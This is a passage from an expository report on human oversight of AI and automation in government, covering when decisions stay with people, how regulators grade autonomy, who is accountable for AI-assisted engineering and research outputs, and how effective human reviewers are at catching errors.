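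Traditionally, controllers also carry out the action by sending commands from the ground. NASA considers this reliable but hard to scale to large constellations, where satellites may plan and carry out manoeuvres themselves. It recommends that such satellites report their plans early enough for screening and that controllers be able to pause or abort any manoeuvre. Space Command screens plans every eight hours, so the process can take up to 16 hours if a plan just misses one round. This arrangement puts the satellite at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with many hours for a veto. The satellite should also keep to its announced plan, even if a more efficient one becomes available, because other operators will be planning around it.

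### Criteria for keeping a decision with a person

The satellite example suggests several reasons for leaving a decision to a person, though each needs some qualification. The most obvious is irreversibility. An agency can't reassemble a satellite the way it can withdraw a draft report. But even a routine manoeuvre uses fuel that can't be recovered, and waiting can also be irreversible, because an operator who passes the commitment point while waiting for approval loses the chance to move the satellite. Irreversibility is a useful criterion only if the designer compares the worst result of acting with the worst result of waiting.

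People should also keep decisions that require value judgements. Software can estimate the chance of a collision, but people have to decide how much fuel or observing time a mission should give up to reduce it. NASA notes that the threshold for acting depends on an operator's tolerance for risk and on how many manoeuvres it can manage. A cautious mission might choose 1 in 100,000. An operator with more dangerous approaches than it can handle might accept a tenfold higher risk where a collision would produce little debris. Once people have set the threshold, software can apply it to thousands of cases. People need to take back a decision only when it involves something they didn't weigh when setting the threshold, such as the satellite sending images of a hurricane to emergency services.

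Sometimes the law specifies who must decide. Legal authority is the easiest criterion to apply, because an agency can look up who holds it, but having the authority does not mean that a person will decide well. An official may have to sign a decision that she has no means of examining, although the requirement at least identifies someone who can refuse.

People may also be better at handling unfamiliar conditions. In July 1969, the guidance computer on the Apollo 11 lander was steering towards a crater surrounded by boulders, and Neil Armstrong took over to fly past it. He could see the hazard, which the computer could not detect, and he had practised landings extensively. A controller who sees only the software's data and has never met a similar fault lacks both advantages. Designers also need a way to detect unfamiliar conditions and return control to a person, as NASA's check on tracking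 data can do.

A person can make a decision only if there is time to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and send a command before the harm arrives. A satellite analyst may have many hours, while the crew of a failing rocket may have a second or two. Too little time is a good reason to exclude a person, but plenty of time is a weaker reason to include one, since a reviewer may use it for other work.

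The remaining criterion is whether a person can judge the output at all. NASA's *Guidance- 990* (2025), written for the boards that review research on human subjects, warns that generative AI results need human judgement because some look factual and confident but are wholly or partly wrong. It also warns that researchers may not know how a system reaches its results, which makes the risk to participants hard to assess. A board then has the authority to approve a study but may lack a sound basis for doing so. When nobody can judge individual outputs, the agency should have a person decide something they can judge, such as whether the system's test results justify using it and for what purposes.

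### When there is no time to ask

These criteria often conflict. An abort during a rocket launch is irreversible and may happen in conditions nobody has seen before, and both are reasons to involve a person. But if the vehicle is about to break up, a crew that has to approve the abort may die before they can do so.

OMB allows for such cases in a footnote to M-25-21. It gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, so that requiring human approval would not be practicable. The agency must still determine suitable oversight and accountability. It could, for example, have people set the conditions for activation, test how often the mechanism activates wrongly or fails to activate, and investigate each activation.

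The exception matters mainly for mechanisms that have learned from data. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so the memorandum does not cover a switch that closes a valve at a fixed pressure. It would cover a model that closes the same valve after detecting a pattern associated with leaks in its training data, and the model's errors would be harder to predict than the switch's.

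People have accepted an automatic safety system on US F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed. A pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn can't approve a recovery, so the system pulls up by itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and acts at the last moment if the pilot hasn't. It waits until then partly to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, since pilots might switch off a system that often took control unnecessarily. Pilots can also override it.

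Distance, like urgency, can leave no time for a person to step in. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. When the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes and the signal took about eleven, so the landing was already over when controllers learned that the descent had begun. Engineers had made the important choices in advance by mapping the hazards and defining what counted as a safe site. The onboard software then chose a site within reach.

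During most of a deep-space mission, a spacecraft that detects a serious fault can enter safe mode. It stops non-essential work, keeps itself powered and at a safe temperature, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. Safe mode is the kind of graceful degradation that NASA's 2021 framework called for, and it leaves diagnosis and recovery to people. But a spacecraft can't pause halfway through a landing, and one that stops its engine during the burn to enter orbit may fly past the planet for good. Designers therefore have to identify the periods when waiting is more dangerous than continuing, and give the spacecraft more authority during them.

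### Where regulators draw the line

NASA's human-rating requirements for spacecraft that carry people (NPR 8705.2C, issued in 2017) combine automatic action with a general commitment to crew authority, and they specify the exceptions. The launch system must detect an impending catastrophic failure during ascent and start an abort automatically. The crew must be able to override automated functions, including an automatic abort, as long as switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. NASA also requires manual control of the spacecraft's path and attitude, except in the part of the ascent through the atmosphere where structural and heating margins are too small for manual control to help.

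The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels in its March 2024 guidance. Level 1 systems supply and analyse information for people (1A) or support their decisions (1B). At Level 2, people and AI work as a team. The person directs the system and keeps full authority at 2A, but has only partial authority at 2B. Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which human authority is limited or absent. The levels broadly follow the four-stage model, since the system takes on more of the decision and the action at higher levels. EASA's detailed guidance stops at Level 2. In November 2025, the agency proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

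The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. This affects oversight because a changing system may differ from the one engineers tested, while test results for a fixed system still apply to the system pilots use. The agency also asks engineers not to treat AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

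The NRC set out notional levels of AI autonomy in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. At level 1, AI supplies insight to a human decision-maker. At level 2, it makes recommendations that a person vets and carries out. At level 3, it makes decisions under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without human intervention. The commission used the levels to plan its work, and they are not a licensing rule.

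The commission's existing reactor rules allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, but they require protection systems to start automatically when conditions call for it. Once a protective action has begun, it must run to completion, and operators must take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. These rules limit operators' ability to interrupt automation, whereas NASA protects the crew's power to override it. A likely reason for the difference is that a reactor has a reasonably safe state to return to, although it still needs cooling after shutdown, while a rocket in flight often has no such state.

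### Decisions reserved for officials and expert reviewers

US law also reserves some decisions for federal employees, although Congress had contractors in mind, not software. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely connected to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Such functions include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgements in government decisions. They normally exclude gathering information for officials and advising them. In the four-stage model, contractors may help with the first two stages and make recommendations in the third, but an official must choose.

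OMB's 2011 policy letter on the doctrine allows contractors some discretion if existing policy defines the range of acceptable decisions and officials exercise meaningful oversight. Agencies could reasonably apply the same test to AI. If an official may not let a contractor decide which competing projects to fund, it would be strange to let the contractor's model decide. The analogy is weaker when an official adopts a precise rule and has the agency's own software apply it, because the official has arguably already made the decision. The analogy also doesn't solve the problem of officials accepting advice without examining it.

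Grant review meets several of the criteria. Reviewers must decide what is worth funding, and they have the expertise to judge proposals and usually have weeks to do so. In June 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. In December 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) barred reviewers from uploading proposals or review information to AI tools it had not approved.

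Both agencies were concerned mainly about confidentiality rather than the quality of AI's judgement. An approved, secure tool would meet the NSF's concern, but NIH's ban, as worded, would still apply to it. In July 2025 NIH also announced a cap of six applications per principal investigator a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. An agency that can limit its workload can leave the judging to people, but a satellite operator can't limit the number of objects that cross its path.

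### The dispute over the final decision

Some people hold that a person must always make the final decision. Their best argument is that designers can't foresee every situation, and an automated system will carry on with a wrong action unless somebody can stop it. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. The crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died. A pilot's authority is little use in such a case unless the aircraft also provides clear information and an effective way to take over. Defenders of human control also argue that software can't be accountable, so automating the final decision may leave someone far from the event to answer for it.

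Others would remove people from a decision when their intervention makes results worse. Their strongest example is Three Mile Island. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant and coolant escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators reduced the flow because an instrument led them to think the system contained too much water. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They had the final decision, but poor training and misleading instruments left them badly prepared to make it.

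These accidents don't settle the dispute, since each side can cite its own disasters and successful interventions often go unrecorded. The answer depends largely on which decision a person keeps. A person can decide whether an emergency pump should start automatically, and under what conditions, without having to approve each start. People then keep authority over the system, but don't have to operate it in an emergency, when they may do worse than the machine. The harder case, which this doesn't resolve, is a situation that the system's designers didn't foresee and that no one has enough time to understand.

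Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, take a position between the two sides. They interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields including defence, aviation and energy, and proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an AI system's authority should match the testing, containment, traceability and human oversight around it. More authority than those safeguards support would create risk, and less would cause needless delay. One interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles, had a customer who wanted autonomous operation at the press of a button. The consultant thought the project would have to be divided into 250 parts that engineers could test separately.

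Dividing a task in this way also lets an agency settle the dispute separately for each part. Where decisions are frequent and outcomes soon become known, as in weather forecasting, the agency can record what the system recommended, what the person changed and whether the changes improved the result. If the changes consistently make results worse, the agency has good reason to remove the person from that step. For rare and irreversible decisions, it will have no such record, so it should keep a qualified person in charge wherever there is time for one to act.

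## Who answers for an AI-assisted output

Keeping a qualified person in charge of a decision doesn't settle who answers for the result, because that person usually relies on other people's work. In the pressure tank example, a contractor maintains the agency's AI design tool, which runs on a commercial vendor's model. Suppose one of the proposed welds is too weak, everyone involved approves the design, and the tank bursts.

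### The roles in one engineering analysis

Nine people or organisations could have helped to prevent the accident. OMB and the engineering profession specify only some of their duties, but a sensible division would be:

| Role | What they should answer for |
|---|---|
| Tool owner | Testing the tool, stating its limits and withdrawing it if it becomes unreliable |
| User | Entering correct data, staying within the stated limits and reporting doubtful results |
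| Technical reviewer | Examining the evidence supplied and stating what they did not examine |
| Signing engineer | The design, including the assumptions behind it |
| Official who accepts the risk | Allowing the agency to use the tool despite its known weaknesses |
| Chief AI officer | The agency's process for classifying, reviewing and tracking AI uses |
| Agency head | Appointing these people and giving them enough staff, time and authority |
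| Contractor | The work and checks promised in the contract |
| Model vendor | Describing the model accurately and warning of faults and changes |

Who is at fault for the weld depends on details an investigator would have to reconstruct. If the owner tested the tool only on steel and said so, a user who designed a titanium tank with it should answer for ignoring that limit. If the owner never stated the limit, the user's mistake is easier to excuse. If the vendor changed the model without telling anyone, the owner's tests no longer applied, and nobody at the agency had a reason to repeat them. In each case, the engineer who signed would still have to explain why she accepted the weld.

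In 2021, McLarney and colleagues proposed that NASA have a hierarchy of individuals, with someone responsible for the whole system and for each part. This is sensible because parts that work separately can fail together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software supplied thruster data in imperial units and another's expected metric ones. But in the same passage, McLarney and colleagues allowed a sub-organisation or NASA as a whole to be responsible instead, which would leave an investigator with no particular person to question. Their provisional list of roles included data scientists, application owners, security staff and an internal auditor, but not the engineer who relies on an output or the official who accepts the risk.

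### Accepting the risk

OMB tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept the risk of an AI use "at the lowest appropriate level". It encourages them to choose officials who already answer for the mission's outcome. For the tank tool, that official would probably be the manager of the project that needs the tanks, because she knows what a burst would destroy and what a delay would cost. But she also has a schedule to meet and may be too junior to stop work that her superiors want finished. OMB does not explain how to tell which level is appropriate, and it presents delegation partly as a way for agencies to act quickly.

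The independent reviewer is meant to counter this pressure. He must identify concerns or gaps in the impact assessment, and the agency must pass his comments to the official who signs. But OMB gives him no power to block the tool and does not require the official to answer him. If he warned that nobody had tested the tool on titanium, the official could still sign, though his written warning would make it hard for her to claim later that she didn't know. The Department of the Interior (2025) requires its chief AI officer to arrange for this review to take place before an official accepts the risk.

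NASA gives reviewers more power over ordinary engineering risks. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, it strengthened the role of technical authorities. These are engineering, safety and health specialists who report outside the project. Under NASA's risk management rules, a manager needs their agreement to accept a significant risk to safety or mission success. If the risk threatens people, those people must also consent. An agency could apply the same procedure to an AI tool without waiting for OMB to require it.

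The official's signature covers the use of the tool, not each design it produces, so an official who accepted the risk in March has not approved a tank that an engineer designs in October. OMB also separates this decision from the authorisation that every federal information system needs, which mainly concerns security and privacy. The tool could therefore have two valid approvals from people who had never seen the weld.

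Senior officials answer for how well the process works. The chief AI officer oversees compliance and can overrule a decision that a use is not high-impact. The agency head appoints that officer and, in the larger agencies, must convene a governance board chaired at deputy secretary level. In its 2024 compliance plan, NASA described an AI Strategy Board of senior leaders that sets policy and monitors compliance. Members of such a board should have to explain a failure in the process, such as one reviewer being responsible for two hundred tools, but would not be expected to explain technical details such as a particular weld.

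### Contractors and vendors

M-25-21 covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf, so an agency keeps its duties when it hires a contractor to run the tool. A footnote complicates this for science, because the legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors operate. OMB did not spell out how the memorandum applies to them, but the most natural reading is that such a laboratory has no duties under it as an agency, while the agency must still follow the memorandum when the laboratory uses AI on its behalf.

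Model vendors are harder to hold to account. In *Principles of Responsible Work*, the software-testing consultants Bach, Bach and Bolton (2026) point out that under OpenAI's terms, people use its products largely at their own risk. They think a professional can still use such a service responsibly by supervising its output. This is fair for a summary that the user can check, but much less fair if the fault lies inside a model that only the vendor can examine. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and prevents makers from using contract terms to exclude liability to injured people. It would help someone in Europe who was injured by the tank, but not an agency that had lost only the tank.

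Blau, Cerf and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, ask vendors to disclose what their systems cannot verify, to attach well-calibrated confidence estimates to output that nobody can verify, and to archive old versions of their models. Archiving would matter after an accident, because investigators can't repeat an analysis on a model that the vendor has withdrawn. The proposal is a call to the scientific community, and vendors can ignore it unless an agency puts it in a contract.

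### Responsible charge in engineering

Engineers faced a similar problem long before AI, since senior engineers have always signed work that juniors drafted. In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a design certifies that she was in "responsible charge" of it. According to the North Carolina transport department's summary of that state's rule (NCDOT, 2026), she must have full professional knowledge and control of the work. She must also have the authority to change or reject work in progress, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

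The National Society of Professional Engineers defines responsible charge to exclude engineers who only review documents after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in the design. An agency that has an engineer approve finished AI designs would therefore have nobody in responsible charge, even with a human in the loop.

The society's ethics board applied this definition to AI in Case 24-2, described in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to infrastructure at a site he had observed for more than a year. His mentor, who used to check his drafts, had retired. The engineer drafted the report and the plans with AI software he had not used before. He then checked the report's key facts against journal articles and searched for copied wording, but gave the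 plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board found his work on the report partly ethical. He was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but he had put the client's private information into the software without permission and left out necessary technical citations. The board found his work on the plans unethical because he had not maintained responsible charge before sealing them. It did not object to using AI for design in itself. It compared the software to an engineering intern, whose supervisor should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

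The ruling is less consistent about disclosure. In its discussion, the board argued that AI had shaped both documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed it, but it concluded that he had no professional or ethical obligation to do so unless his contract required it. The board also accepted that the report had remained under his direction, although AI wrote the first draft and he did most of his recorded work on the text after that. His year of observing the site is probably the deciding factor, because it let him judge a description of its groundwater independently of the software. An engineer new to the site who made the same checks would have a weaker claim to have directed the report.

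Licensing boards have begun to impose their own duties on licensees. Under *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which North Carolina's licensing board approved, licensees remain fully responsible however much AI assists them. They must also keep detailed records, including the tool's inputs and outputs, to demonstrate responsible charge. A tank designer could meet the record-keeping requirement by saving her inputs, the tool's proposal, her own stress calculation and her reasons for any change.

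ACEC's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), written for US engineering firms, suggests "independent review by the person in responsible charge". Taken literally, this gives one person two incompatible roles, because the engineer in responsible charge must have directed the work, while an independent reviewer is useful because they did not direct it. An agency needs both people for a dangerous design and shouldn't accept one person's signature for both roles.

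State licensing law often exempts engineers who work for the federal government, so many agency engineers never seal a design. Their agencies can still adopt responsible charge as an internal rule. The rule suits a tank, which one engineer can fully understand, better than a spacecraft with thousands of parts. For the spacecraft, an agency would need a responsible engineer for each subsystem and another for how the subsystems fit together.

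### Why software cannot be an author

Scientific journals assign accountability through authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship. A person must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Under the last condition, authors must make sure that any questions about the paper's accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

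ICMJE says that journals should not accept chatbots as authors because chatbots cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must check AI output carefully, be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, and disclose their use of AI when they submit it. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, reached the same conclusion in a position statement of February 2023. It added that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE holds authors fully responsible for every part of a manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced, and says they must disclose which tool they used and how. Blau and colleagues extend the same duty to data, images and inferences, which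 they say scientists should validate with suitable methods.

These authorship rules prevent researchers from blaming a chatbot, but they don't ensure that anyone has understood the work. A scientist can truthfully agree to be accountable for an analysis she can't check. Responsible charge is stricter because the engineer must have directed the work and be able to explain it. Authorship is better suited to large collaborations, where no one understands everything, and ICMJE expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for specific other parts.

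### When it is fair to hold someone accountable

A rule can make anyone accountable, but blaming someone is fair only if she could have acted differently and could have known that she should. A reviewer therefore needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over what happens next, enough time to use both, and the authority to refuse. The engineer who signs for the tank lacks knowledge if she has never seen the tool's test results. She lacks control if the factory has already started welding, and time if forty designs arrive in an afternoon. She has little authority if her manager can find another engineer to sign, although by refusing she avoids answering for the design.

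These conditions also rule out some excuses. An engineer who could have read the test results but chose not to can't plead ignorance. Lack of time doesn't fully excuse an engineer who signed a design without objecting if she was free to leave it unsigned. She is to blame for certifying that she had checked the weld, even if she isn't to blame for the weld itself.

Overseers may also not know whether they have any control. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the assistant was updated with that feedback only once, because the lecturer first wanted to establish how good it was. The researchers' redesign of the tutors' interface made the work more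 stimulating, but the tutors still didn't know whether their corrections mattered. It would have been unfair to blame a tutor if the assistant had kept misleading students in a way that the tutor had already reported.

Managers can undermine these conditions without meaning to. Bach and colleagues argue that supervising AI responsibly takes considerable time, but employers adopt AI to save time, so they can end up rewarding employees for supervising it badly. After a failure, managers can blame poor work and employees can blame the deadline. Neither excuse is fully convincing if both knew there was no time to check.

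### Moral crumple zones

The person nearest to a failure often gets the blame even when these conditions don't hold. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

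One of the cases in her 2019 paper is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the controls changed to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept as valid, and it started again when he lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to make things worse. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

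The pilots made serious errors, which Elish does not deny, but she argues that much of the public account focused on those errors and paid less attention to the conditions that made them likely. Automation had left the crew with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then suddenly returned control to them with unreliable instruments. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both companies in May 2026.

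The tank engineer could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the design, and it is easier to accuse her of failing to check a weld than to explain that the tool's owner had tested it on the wrong material or that a department had cut the number of reviewers. Bach and colleagues argue that an operator who can't reject the AI's work becomes a scapegoat. The power to reject it is necessary but not enough, since the pilots of flight 447 had full authority over the aircraft but lacked clear information about what it was doing.

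### An experiment on choice and responsibility

People may also feel less responsible when an AI system narrows their choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone. On each of ten flights, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, what looked like an AI safety system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

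Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Otherwise, the number of options made no significant difference, and people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Those with one option made better, faster decisions, which is unsurprising because the only available action was correct. Cutting the options from six to four or two didn't significantly improve accuracy, so the restriction made the drone safer only when it left people no choice.

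An engineer who can only approve or reject one AI-generated design is in much the same position as the one-option group. Participants in the experiment could also reject, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting every action could not save the drone. An engineer's rejection would be more useful because it can send a design back for more work.

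Faas and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. The tenth flight makes this doubtful, because nobody could have prevented that crash, yet participants who had several useless options still felt more responsible than those who had one. They may also have been thinking of crashes they had caused earlier. Even so, the result suggests that the appearance of choice can make people feel responsible for something they can't control. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices. An agency should therefore not treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as evidence that she had real control.

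The participants were not trained overseers, nobody could get hurt, and the researchers measured feelings of responsibility with a questionnaire. According to the paper's abstract, participants' judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

### The responsibility gap

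Perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed for some failures. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for a machine when they know how it will behave and can control it. But the makers of a machine that learns from data can't fully predict what it will do, and its operators may not be able to either. If it causes harm through behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, it is unfair to blame any of them, and the machine can't be blamed either.

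The most direct reply to Matthias's argument is that people can foresee that a system will make errors without foreseeing each one. The tank tool's owner may not know which weld the tool will get wrong, but he can test it on a thousand designs and learn that it gets about ten wrong. If the agency then uses it without an adequate check, officials have knowingly accepted that risk. This reply answers much of the argument when an agency has tested the tool under realistic conditions. It is less convincing when a tool fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, or when many people each made a small, defensible decision.

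Lawmakers could close part of the gap by making a system's owner or maker compensate people for any harm, whoever was at fault. John Danaher, another philosopher, argued in 2016 that this would still leave a "retribution gap", because people also want to punish someone who deserves it. Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, replied to the original argument in 2015 that whether a gap appears depends on the responsibilities people agree on while they develop a technology. Her reply is the most useful to an agency, which can assign those responsibilities before it uses a tool.

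*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

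If an agency cares more about the safety of the technicians who stand next to its tanks than about the tanks' weight, a tool that makes the tanks as light as possible fails the tracking condition, even if an engineer approves every design. The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the tool and expect to answer for it. The chain of roles fails this condition if the contractor understands the tool but expects the agency to answer for it, and the agency's engineer, who does expect to answer for it, doesn't understand it.

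This standard does not require anyone to approve each action. The automatic system that pulls an F-16 away from the ground could meet it while the pilot is unconscious, if the system responds to pilots' reasons for flying low and someone who understands it accepts responsibility for it. The standard's weakness is that it does not specify how well a system must track people's reasons or how much the responsible person must understand. An agency still has to set those thresholds and test whether its staff and tools meet them.

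### Deloitte's refund in Australia

A 2025 case shows how these questions arise when a contractor does the work. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July, Chris Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment.

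In October, the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte first disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong but did not say publicly whether AI had caused the errors. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations that rested on a flawed and originally undisclosed method.

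Deloitte answered for the report by correcting its errors and refunding some money. The department had accepted and published the report, and the AI model ran on the department's own cloud service under its licence, so it was the tool's owner as well as the client. Neither organisation publicly named anyone who had been in charge of checking the report. The refund settled the matter between Deloitte and the department, but it did nothing for welfare recipients, who depended on the review to find faults in the system that penalised them.

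When an agency hires a contractor for similar work, the contract can require the firm to disclose how it uses AI, keep the inputs and outputs, and name a professional who has directed the work and can answer questions about it. The agency also needs someone on its own staff who knows enough to ask those questions before it accepts the report.

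## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

Even a reviewer who knows the subject, has enough time and is free to refuse will miss some errors. The number missed depends on both the reviewer's skill and how often the AI is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a review step

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2 per cent are wrong. A reviewer who examines them all catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good outputs. She therefore stops ten of the 20 errors, signs off on the other ten, and rejects 49 of the 980 good outputs.

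So 49 of her 59 rejections are mistaken. Each mistaken rejection delays a colleague needlessly, and she soon learns that when she and the tool disagree, the tool is usually right. She will be tempted to reject fewer outputs, and more errors will then pass. Most of her rejections are mistaken because the tool's error rate is low, not because her judgement is unusually poor. If 20 per cent of the outputs were wrong, the same reviewer would make 140 rejections, and 100 of them would be correct.

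At six minutes per output, the review takes 100 hours, or ten hours for each error she stops. The general formulas are:

Errors passed = N × p × (1 − d)

Mistaken rejections = N × (1 − p) × f

Here N is the number of outputs, p is the share that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects.

More time per output should raise the detection rate, but with diminishing returns. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory for the detection rate, d = 1 − exp(−V/κ), where V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If six minutes of checking finds half the errors, 12 minutes finds three-quarters and 18 minutes finds seven-eighths. The agency would have to check for 300 hours to cut the ten missed errors to two or three.

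With the numbers above, checking is worthwhile in this model only if a missed error would take about seven hours longer to deal with than one the reviewer catches. A weak weld in a tank easily meets that test, but a clumsy sentence in an internal memo doesn't. The model also predicts that a worker who knows the tool's true error rate will check less as the tool improves, so about the same number of errors will get through until the tool is good enough to use without checking. Until then, a better tool would make the work faster but no more accurate. Lijo hasn't tested this prediction on people.

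### When checking cancels the time saved

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With the tool, someone spends A minutes giving instructions and waiting, V minutes reviewing the output and R minutes redoing it if they reject it. If r is the share of outputs they reject, the tool saves time only when:

A + V + rR < H

Using AI stops saving time once the review time, V, reaches H − A − rR, where H is the time the task takes by hand, A is the setup time, r is the share of outputs rejected and R is the time needed to redo one. If the task takes 15 minutes by hand and two minutes to set up, and the reviewer redoes the rejected 5.9 per cent by hand, the limit is about 12 minutes, so a six-minute review saves time. If the task takes only eight minutes by hand, the limit is about five and a half minutes, and a six-minute review makes the process slower than not using AI.

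The time saved by using AI can be very short. Doctors in some US hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which the drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, so another 20 seconds of checking would have cancelled the saving. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

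Claims about AI's speed often leave out the time people spend reviewing its work. OpenAI announced that its best models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper reports that GPT-5 makes experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when they review every output and redo the failures. Even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, review time would limit the gain to 3.6 times. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that limit will stay the same unless experts spend less time reviewing each output.

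The time a tool saves also has to exceed the time spent fixing any extra errors. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks than people working without it. It is worth using only if an extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 divided by 0.03) to fix.

### When a second reviewer helps

An agency might respond by adding another reviewer, who examines the 941 outputs that the first one approved. The number of errors that pass both is:

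Errors passed = N × p × (1 − d) × m

Here m is the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second also misses. If the second reviewer catches half of them, five errors pass instead of ten. But reviewers with the same training who read the same evidence may overlook the same errors. If m is 1, all ten still pass, even though two people have approved the outputs. Review time rises to 194 hours in either case. If the second reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of good outputs, mistaken rejections roughly double to 96.

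For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so they missed many different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which combining the systems' results would have increased. Human reviewers may also overlap more or less than these systems did in the errors they catch.

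### Why attention fails

The formulas treat the detection rate as fixed, but it depends on the reviewer's working conditions. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point that the more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows the situation, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. Operators can lose skill over years and lose track of a situation within minutes.

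People are also poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched images for a target, as a baggage screener does. They missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

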